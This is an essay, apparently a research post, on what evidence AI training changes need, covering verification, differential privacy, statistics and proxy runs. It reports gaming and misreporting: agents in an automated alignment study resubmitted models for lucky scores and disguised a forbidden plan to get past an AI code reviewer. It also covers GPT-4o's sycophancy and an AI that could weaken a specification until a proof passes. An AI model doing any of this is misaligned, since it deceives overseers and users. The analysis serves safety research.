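Engineers have written useful formulas of this kind for small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The inputs describe the speeds and courses of two aircraft, and one formula requires the network to report no conflict whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. People can see that this rule is sensible without referring to an older network.

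A developer can also use the old model as a partial reference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the standard language for such formulas that can refer to several networks at once. A formula in this version could require the new model to agree with the old one on certain inputs. The developer would still have to choose those inputs, and a proof would cover only what the formula specifies.

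### No known shortcut through a training run

A proof about a kernel covers every possible training step, so the engineer doesn't need to know which states the run will visit. A new learning rate changes the steps themselves. The engineer then needs to know the state after the last step, and the only general way to find it is to carry out the run.

A developer could instead try to prove something about every state the run might reach. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this for tampered data. Given an assumed limit on how much an attacker can alter the training examples, the method computes a set that is certain to contain all the weights training could produce. This set gives worst-case limits on the model's performance and on how often a backdoor would work. The proof applies to any gradient-based training method.

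The difficulty is that the computed set also contains weights that training could never produce, and this excess can grow at every step. Take a model with a single weight w that should learn the number y. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − 0.1·(w(t) − y) = 0.9·w(t) + 0.1·y

If an attacker can change y by up to 0.1, the last expression shows that w never ends up more than 0.1 from where it would have been. But a program that uses the middle expression and computes a range for each term separately doesn't account for the same w appearing in both terms, so its margin r becomes 1.1r + 0.01 at each step. After 100 steps the margin is about 1,378, which is correct but too loose to be useful. The fix is obvious for one weight, but keeping the margin small is far harder when billions of weights interact over many thousands of steps.

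Developers do predict some results of a run in advance, using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller or shorter runs. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used one to plan the training of a language model with 1 billion weights. For each configuration they tried, they trained five models for different numbers of steps, T, and fitted the final losses, L, to the curve

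L = E + A/T^α

where E, A and α are constants. Their scaling law predicted the loss of the full run to within 1%. This is a good forecast, but it isn't a proof, and it concerns only the loss, in which a rare backdoor would hardly show. Developers have no similarly reliable curve for how often a model will flatter its users, or for whether insecure code in its training data will change its advice about marriage.

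### Covering every input to a trained network

Even with the finished weights in hand, a proof about every input is hard. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Katz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network whose output always equals its input. One such network is

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the first ReLU returns x and the second returns 0, so N(x) = x. If x is negative, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x, so N(x) is again x. The proof checks each combination of ReLUs that can be switched on. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, so each ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

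Many combinations can't occur. In the small network, for example, the two ReLUs are never on together. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that avoids most of the splitting and used it to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. They also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Individual networks may still be easy to verify.

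A kernel proof avoids much of this difficulty because it treats the weights as unknown symbols. A proof that two matrix multiplication kernels agree covers any weights, so it holds before, during and after training. A proof about a model's behavior depends on the particular weights that training produced, which follow no simple pattern.

Today's best verifiers compute limits on each layer's outputs and split the problem into cases only when the limits are too loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show how limits become too loose. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds y₁ and y₂. A program that uses only the limits on y₁ and y₂, which are −2 and 2 for each, calculates that their sum lies between −4 and 4. The sum is actually 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

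Better methods trace each result back to the inputs, but they need a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved a verifier's peak memory by splitting its matrix calculations between two GPUs, but the limits for one six-layer network became looser by almost 800. A second version stored the weights on both GPUs but assembled each full matrix before using it. It returned the same bits as the original verifier and saved 34% to 39% of the peak memory on wide networks.

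The tasks in the 2026 verification competition give an idea of the sizes that researchers now attempt:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that may vary | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The collision warnings follow set rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image leave its class unchanged |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The checking network finds a car at the requested distance |
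| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | Changes to the chosen pixels leave the image's class unchanged |

The table lists the networks that verifiers had to attempt, and the verifiers didn't necessarily succeed on every task. The number of weights is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a task that varies one pixel of an image is much easier than one that varies them all. The transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models. Their designers shrank them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

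Another part of the competition used six image classifiers that developers had trained specifically so that verifiers could prove them robust. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these networks. For one network, it ran out of time on 14% of the questions.

Each of those questions concerned only tiny changes to one test image. A proof that a classifier will still label a photograph as a cat after such changes doesn't cover a photograph of another cat. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and harmful requests aren't all small variations on a few known examples.

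Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point, so rounding can make the running network slightly violate a property that a verifier has proved. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only with a tolerance of 0.0001 earned full points but could not overturn another verifier's proof.

Researchers have begun to verify parts of language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studied the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for a model's layers and make them interpretable. For GPT-2, it computed limits on how far a stand-in could differ from the original layer when words were replaced with synonyms. It treated each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The differences grew in later layers, and deliberate attacks also found large differences, so loose limits were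 not the only cause. Replacing a single word with a synonym also changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. Even a faster verifier could not prove that GPT-2 is immune to such replacements, because the claim is false.

Developers could instead train a network to be easier to verify. A network has a *Lipschitz bound* of K if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most K times that distance. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 145 million weights with a bound below 10. It predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the ordinary model, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule out anything of practical interest. The network's actual behavior was far less extreme than that bound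 allows. On one batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model.

### Properties without a formal definition

A verifier needs a formula that refers to the network's inputs and outputs, but there is no agreed formula for honesty. A rule that every statement must be true would count an honest mistake as a lie, and it would allow a model to mislead people with carefully chosen facts. A rule that the model must say only what it believes would need a formula for what a network believes, and researchers don't agree on one.

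One way around this is to use a second network to evaluate the first one's output. The image generators in the table above draw a road scene with a car at a requested distance. Nobody can write a formula over pixels for "a car 20 meters away", so the designers joined the generator to a network that estimates the distance, and the verifier checks that the estimate matches the request. A successful proof guarantees only this match, and a person looking at the picture might not see a car at that distance. If a developer used a second network to judge honesty in the same way, the proof would be only as reliable as that network's judgments.

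Some properties hold whatever the weights are, so an engineer can prove them from the code without any training. In a normal language model, for example, no prediction can depend on later tokens. A check for this property would have caught the attention changes that gave the model access to the answers in Si and colleagues' experiments, and still accepted legitimate new architectures. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that the architecture should guarantee alignment in general. But a property that holds for all weights also holds for an untrained network, so it can't distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one with the same architecture.

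### Rice's theorem applies to both kinds of change

Melo and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem of 1953 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. The theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes, such as whether it ever returns 0. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has it. This rules out only a method that works for every model, so it doesn't explain why developers can't prove a particular new model safe.

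The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it for every program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) explains that an algorithm that could decide one of the properties in Rice's theorem could also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. A variant of the proof shows why the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change. For any program P, one can build an AI model that reads a prompt of n tokens, runs P for n steps, insults the user if P has stopped by then, and otherwise answers politely. This model answers every prompt politely if and only if P never stops, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given model is always polite could also solve the halting problem.

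The same construction works for kernels. Suppose a kernel multiplies two n-by-n matrices, runs P for n steps, and returns a wrong product if P has stopped. It agrees with the reference at every size if and only if P never stops, so the equivalence of arbitrary kernels is also undecidable. Driscoll and colleagues can still prove many real kernels equivalent because useful kernels mostly fall in a restricted class with fixed sizes and a fixed sequence of instructions.

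A trained network also falls in a restricted class, because one pass through it takes a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. The NP-completeness result for ReLU networks implies that an algorithm can settle the question, since every NP-complete problem is decidable. If a language model has a limit on the length of its prompts and answers, a computer could in principle try all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts, but this would take far too much computation in practice.

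Melo and colleagues also propose that developers guarantee that a model always stops, but that alone wouldn't make its conduct decidable. The rude model above stops after every prompt, yet its politeness remains undecidable if prompts can be any length. Undecidability could still matter for an AI system that writes and runs programs with no limit on their length or running time.

### What differential privacy guarantees

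*Differential privacy* limits how much any one training record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible models. Training is differentially private, with constants ε and δ, if

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The set S can be "all dishonest models", even though nobody can define that set, because the theorem only compares two probabilities and can be applied without knowing which models belong to S. It also covers the whole training run without anyone having to examine the final network.

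The proof goes from single steps to the whole run, much as it does for a kernel. At each step, the program shrinks each record's gradient if it exceeds a set size, sums the gradients, and adds enough random noise to mask the contribution of any one record. A further theorem adds up the small effects that remain over all the steps. The shrinking and the noise change what the model learns, so the developer has to alter the training recipe to obtain the guarantee.

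Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma this way from the beginning. Their guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, a trait that would appear in 1% of training runs without a given sequence could appear in at most 7.4% of runs with it. The team tested about a million passages from the training data and found no sign that the model had memorized any of them.

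The guarantee greatly reduced the model's performance. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues describe its overall usefulness as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. A large loss on trivia is expected, because a model that hardly depends on any single training sequence can't learn a fact that appears in only one.

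The guarantee weakens quickly when several records change together, because the factors multiply. For k records the factor is e^(kε), and δ grows as well. With ε = 2 and a trait that would otherwise appear in 1% of runs, two sequences could raise the share to about 55%. For three the limit is above 100%, so the theorem no longer says anything. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor. Even if each document filled just one sequence, the factor would be

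e^(250 × 2) = e^500 ≈ 10²¹⁷

A single document can exceed the limit too. Some documents appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy as a separate record. The factor for one such document can therefore reach e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

Differential privacy therefore gives a useful bound on the effect of one stray record, but not on the effect of a new dataset. Its guarantee does not cover a new architecture or learning rate, since neither changes the records.

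### Unlearning and convergence theorems

Certified unlearning is for developers who have to delete records from a model already trained on them. The obvious method is to retrain without the records, and this defines the right result, much as a reference implementation does for a kernel. A certified method requires less computation and comes with a proof that its models have nearly the same distribution as retrained ones, usually within the same kind of factor e^ε.

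For a very simple model the match can be exact. If a model stores only the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5, and has to forget the 9, it can compute

(3 × 5 − 9) / 2 = 3

This is the average of 2 and 4. In a deep network, a record affects every later training step, so nobody can subtract its effect as neatly. The strongest certificates cover models with a single best set of weights, such as some linear classifiers. Even a perfect certificate guarantees only that the model is like one that never saw the record. Another record may contain the same phone number, and the retrained model may have faults of its own.

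Convergence theorems describe where training ends up. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and the learning rate η is small enough, then after T steps of plain gradient descent

loss − lowest possible loss ≤ d² / (2ηT)

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the nearest best ones. Take the earlier model with two weights, where every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 fits the data. From (0, 0), the nearest such pair is (0.6, 1.2), so d² is 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss after 1,000 steps is at most 0.009. But the theorem holds equally well for a run that starts at (1, 0) and ends at (1.4, 0.8), where the model makes different predictions on new inputs. It guarantees a low loss without determining what the model has learned.

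The loss of a deep network isn't convex, and the usual theorems for non-convex losses guarantee only that the gradient is close to zero at some point during training. In the earlier one-weight example with the loss (w² − 1)²/4, the gradient is zero at the two best values, 1 and −1, but also at 0, a local maximum between them.

### From proofs to tests in self-improving systems

Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal, *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its goal, expressed as a utility function, and then searches through possible proofs. It must also prove that looking for a better rewrite would be less useful than accepting this one, which is why Schmidhuber calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal.

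A faster kernel would be one of the easier cases for such a machine. If the kernel returns the same results in less time, and saving time counts toward the goal, the benefit follows almost directly. For a new learning rate, the machine would have to prove something about the model that training would produce, which raises all the difficulties described above. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that the axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone does not prevent a proof. The practical problem is finding a suitable model of a complex learning system and then a proof about it.

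*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) does not require proof. It describes a coding agent, a language model with tools for writing software, that edits its own code. The system tests the new versions on programming benchmarks and keeps promising ones in an archive, from which it picks versions to edit further. These edits change the agent's code rather than a training recipe, but they are meant to alter its behavior, so they raise the same problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes *Darwin Gödel Machine* as relaxing the requirement from proof to "empirical validation".

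A benchmark score measures how well an agent performs now, whereas Schmidhuber's proof also had to cover how a rewrite would affect future improvements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), is designed to account for some of these later effects by judging whole family lines of agents, but the result is still an estimate from test results.

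A change can also pass a test without being an improvement. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. A rule that accepted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks let through at least one change that was harmful or had no effect in 76.5% of the sequences.

Their alternative requires statistical evidence for each change and limits the risk over the whole sequence. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. The k-th test may then have an error probability of at most

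0.05 / (k(k + 1))

This allows 2.5% for the first test, about 0.8% for the second and 0.4% for the third, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow. But later changes need stronger evidence, and the system may reject real improvements. The guarantee covers only the chosen score, and it holds only if the system cannot edit its own tests. Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite even its proof searcher if it first proved that doing so was useful.

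Wu and colleagues also distinguish between adopting a trained model and adopting the procedure that trained it. For a model, each observation compares the old and new versions on a fresh question. A procedure that produced a better model with one seed may produce a worse one with another, so each observation of a procedure is a pair of complete training runs.

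## What evidence should each kind of change need before it is adopted?

A behavior-preserving change needs evidence that it returns the same result as the version it replaces, and engineers can get that evidence without training a model. A behavior-altering change needs repeated training runs of the old and new recipes, tests for harm as well as improvement, and a quick way to restore the old model. Even then, it may have a rare fault that no test has found. This difference is a reason to let software adopt the changes it has proved equivalent and have people decide on the rest. This policy is safest when the proof shows that the results match bit for bit, and it needs a few extra rules to keep software from adopting altering changes by mistake.

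### Comparing a gain with the seed spread

A new random seed alone can change the score, so a developer has to compare a gain with the spread of scores across seeds before attributing it to a new recipe.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, made this comparison for *pre-pretraining*, a short warm-up on artificial sequences before a model sees ordinary text. In their main version, the model spends 500 steps on strings of interleaved brackets and then trains normally for 10,000 steps. They trained a 3-billion-weight model with and without the warm-up, using three seeds for each, and tested it on ten general benchmarks and on BLiMP, which measures whether a model prefers grammatical sentences:

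| Seed | General score without the warm-up | Gain in general score | Gain on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 54.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 54.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

The general score without the warm-up varied by only 0.5 points, while the gain was at least 1.7. With d for the average gain and s for the standard deviation of the three gains, the usual 95% confidence interval is

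d ± 4.30 · s/√3 = 1.83 ± 0.29

The true average gain therefore probably lies between 1.5 and 2.1 points. The same formula gives a range from −1.3 to 1.8 for BLiMP, so we can't tell from these runs whether the warm-up helps with grammar, which earlier researchers had credited for the method's success. The multiplier of 4.30 is large because the spread is hard to estimate from three runs. It would be 12.7 for two runs and 2.26 for ten.

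The spread between seeds can be much larger than this. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations of up to 2 points on individual benchmarks among 1-billion-weight models that differed only in seed. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a gain of 1.8 points in one pair of runs would be very weak evidence of an improvement.

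The measured effect of a change can also depend on when it is measured. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model size and training data. In half of them, the effect on BLiMP at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average effect over the second half of training. For one small model, the effect was a gain of 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but an average loss of 0.3. The effect on the general score had the same sign by both measures in all 12 combinations.

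Extra training could also have explained the gain, so the team trained other models for 500 extra steps on ordinary text. At 3 billion weights, this raised the general score by only 0.2 points on average. But the team ran the three seeds on only one model size and one data mixture. They ran most other combinations once, because the 3-billion-weight experiments had already used about a trillion tokens. On one of the other mixtures, the 3-billion-weight model gained nothing from the warm-up.

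A developer who picks the best of many recipes should also rerun the winner with new seeds and judge it only by the new scores, because its original score is probably too high. If 150 recipes are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 2.6 points too high on average.

### Showing that nothing important got worse

A better average can hide a loss in some ability that matters. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they have to show that a new drug that is cheaper or easier to take works nearly as well as an old one. They use a *non-inferiority test*, in which they choose a margin before the trial, the largest loss they would accept. They adopt the new drug only if the trial rules out a larger loss.

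The test puts the burden of proof on the change. If a developer instead adopts every recipe that shows no statistically significant decline, a small test will let almost anything through. Suppose the old and new models each answer 70% of 200 questions correctly. Treating the two results as independent, the largest loss that the data can't rule out, at 95% confidence, is

1.645 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.075

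A tie on 200 questions is compatible with a real decline of 7.5 percentage points. To rule out a decline of more than 2 points, the developer would need about 2,800 questions, even if the scores tied exactly. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually reduces the number needed.

This result would apply only to the two models tested. A claim about the recipe again requires training runs with several seeds. The developer also has to test every ability worth protecting separately, and nobody has a complete list of those abilities, for the same reason that nobody can write a full specification of the new model.

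### Ruling out rare failures

For a failure that should never happen, a developer can run many trials and hope to see none. If the model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a developer who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million. At one failure per million messages, a service that answers a billion messages a day could produce up to 1,000 failures daily.

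The trials also have to resemble what the model will encounter in use. Three million clean answers to arithmetic questions don't show how a model treats someone in distress. If a backdoor responds only to a certain phrase, a test without that phrase won't find it. Attackers choose prompts to cause failures, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts doesn't mean they will rarely succeed.

A judge, either a person or a program, must also recognize the failures. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, people will have to read about 3,000 wrongly flagged answers after three million trials.

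### Small runs as a guide to large ones

Repeating a full training run for every idea would cost too much, so developers first test ideas in proxy runs, which use smaller models or less data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the standard approach to choosing data, which is to train a small model on each candidate dataset and rank the datasets by the models' benchmark accuracy or loss.

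Magnusson and colleagues measured how often this ranking is right. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion weights. Results at 150 million weights predicted the better recipe for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so about 60 of the 300 predictions were wrong. They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to the smaller runs, but none gave better decisions for the same amount of computation.

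Some benchmarks were far easier to predict than others. Very small runs were enough for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, beat trivial guessing only when they used partly finished runs at the full size. Recording the probability of the correct answer instead of the accuracy often helped. In a small model, a better dataset may raise that probability from 10% to 20% without changing the accuracy, because a wrong answer stays at 40%. With probabilities, several benchmarks, including two for programming, became more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the computation of a full-size run.

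*Olmix* (2026) examines how to mix data from different sources and finds that a proxy model can be too small to be reliable. The rank correlation with 1-billion-weight models was about 0.90 for proxies with 30 million weights but only 0.73 for those with 1 million.

Small proxy runs can also misrank datasets because of their hyperparameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out that researchers usually test all datasets with the same hyperparameters, whereas the team that trains the final model tunes them for the chosen dataset. Even a small change in the learning rate could change how the datasets rank. Proxy runs with a very low learning rate gave rankings that carried over better to larger models.

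The ranking of fine-tuning recipes also carries over only roughly from small models to larger ones. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for recipes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tried seven of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, the best recipe scored 5.9 points higher than the fourth best, but the gap between them shrank to 0.1 points on the larger one. The recipe that had ranked third fell to fifth.

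A developer can test a proxy before relying on it. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 140 machine-learning research tasks for AI agents, accepts a scaled-down experiment only if it reproduces the published ranking of known methods. This is a sensible minimum, though a new method may respond to scale differently from the old ones.

All these studies predict average performance, but harmful side effects may not show up in a small model at all. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, only two very large models became clearly misaligned with both seeds. A developer who first tried that data on a small model would probably have seen no problem.

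### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update had done well in the company's tests. It combined several post-training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

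In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that a combination of training changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. User feedback can make it worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results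 and later called this the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had recognized that the model was flattering people and reinforcing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

More trials of the same kind would not have helped, because an A/B test that measures whether users like a model is a poor way to find a fault that users like. The new reward had the same weakness. Testing the changes one at a time also could not show their combined effect. Ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so a developer can't test every combination but has to test at least the one that will be released. Bit-preserving changes don't have this problem, because if each one leaves the result the same, so does any combination.

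OpenAI said afterward that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship program, tested whether AI agents could find behavior-altering changes that make models safer. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the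 model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the new model.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. If the original model scored 0.50 and the new one 0.80, the method had closed 60% of the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an agent that made no progress on one benchmark couldn't make up for it by doing well on another.

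Each kind of misbehavior also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw and that the operating system prevented them from reading. These are the gaps that the best methods closed on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, with the situations that the held-out benchmarks covered:

| Misbehavior | Gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games that reward unethical choices |
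| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | 79% | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violations | 57% | European data-protection rules |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen text-adventure games |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
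| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pressure from a user with a false belief |

The top method beat the original model on all ten held-out benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then chose one leading method for each kind of misbehavior and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where it still helped. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to another while a judge rates the tested model's worst behavior. The new methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison. This is the cleanest evidence that the improvement was real, because the team hadn't used Petri to choose these methods. The improvement did not generalize when the agents optimized only one benchmark.

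Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result on each problem is also the highest of about 150 scores, so luck has probably inflated it.

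The check for lost abilities was much weaker than a non-inferiority test. It used 200 to 300 questions each on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and it rejected a method only if the new model's confidence interval lay entirely below the old one's. A method could therefore lose about 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method against reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. The team acknowledges that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the models' abilities are unchanged.

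A monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and found that agents had cheated in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer that had to approve their code. None of the winning methods involved cheating, but the team warns that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

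In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the score on this audit, so the result is weaker evidence than the Petri tests on the small models. It also covers only problems that researchers already know how to measure, and the team didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

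### Letting software adopt proved changes

A developer could treat the two kinds of change differently. Software would adopt a behavior-preserving change as soon as it had a proof, and a person would decide on everything else:

| Change | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the same bits as the reference | A proof, and exact comparisons using the compiled program | Software |
| Equal over the reals | A proof, and rounding tests on numbers from real training | Software, within margins that people have set |
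| Lower-precision number format | Full-length runs compared with the seed spread | People |
| New data, architecture, objective, optimizer or hyperparameters | Several seeds, non-inferiority tests, held-out tests and a gradual release | People |

One reason for the policy is that human review adds little to a machine-checked proof. An engineer reading 300 lines of low-level code is more likely than a proof checker to overlook a missing barrier, and AI systems can write kernels far faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers could spend the hours saved on changes that require judgment.

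Risk also accumulates differently. If each of 100 altering changes has a 1% chance of doing harm that no test detects, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Changes that each preserve every bit leave the model exactly as it was, even when a hundred are combined. Changes that are equivalent only in exact arithmetic can round differently on real hardware. If the developer pre-trains the model again with one of these changes, the effect may be similar to that of a new random seed, so the final model still needs safety tests.

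Chen and colleagues cite a related argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is most dangerous where fallible human judgment has to catch the errors, and safer where an objective test can catch them. A proof that a kernel is equivalent is a stronger test than any of the benchmarks in their study.

### Mislabeled changes and incomplete specifications

One risk of this policy is that people and AI systems will mislabel changes. Many engineers turned on gradient accumulation to save memory without knowing that it altered their loss. One of the human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study pointed out a similar problem in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. These models use *soft-capping*, which replaces a score s with c·tanh(s/c) to keep it between −c and c. Faster attention kernels leave this step out, which corrupts the training loss. If c is 50, soft-capping reduces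 a score of 100 to 48.2 but a score of 1 only to 0.9999, so a tolerance test with small inputs could easily accept the faulty kernel.

The policy can handle this if it ignores the label and relies on the proof. A kernel without soft-capping computes a different formula, so the proof would fail and a person would review the change. A person would also review some harmless changes because the software couldn't find a proof, but this would only cause delay. The developer still has to choose the right things to compare. In reinforcement learning, for example, the software also has to check that the generation and training engines still match.

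A proof also covers only what its specification describes, and the specification may leave out overflow, biased rounding or compiler faults. If the specification is wrong, a correct proof will confirm the wrong behavior. An AI system that writes both the kernel and the specification could weaken the specification until the proof succeeds.

People should therefore approve the specifications, which is manageable because one specification of attention can serve hundreds of kernels. To catch what the proof leaves out, the software can rerun randomly chosen training steps with the trusted kernel and stop if the results differ by more than the agreed standard allows. By the rule of three, 3,000 such checks would have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affected one step in a thousand at random. Some faults would still go undetected, but a human reviewer would probably miss most of them too.

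### How developers use the time they save

A faster kernel doesn't change the model if the developer trains for the same number of steps. But developers often use the saved time to train for more steps, which produces a different and usually more capable model. AlphaEvolve's improvement cut Gemini's training time by 1%. After 50 successive cuts of that size, a developer could run about 1.65 times as many steps on the same budget.

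The number of training steps should count as part of the recipe, so that a longer run needs its own approval. Developers who set a time limit instead can alter the model without editing the recipe. In the search by Si and colleagues, every pre-training run lasted 25 minutes, so a faster kernel would have meant more training. Chen and colleagues' agents also worked within a time limit. Such a system can safely adopt a kernel automatically only if it also fixes the number of steps.

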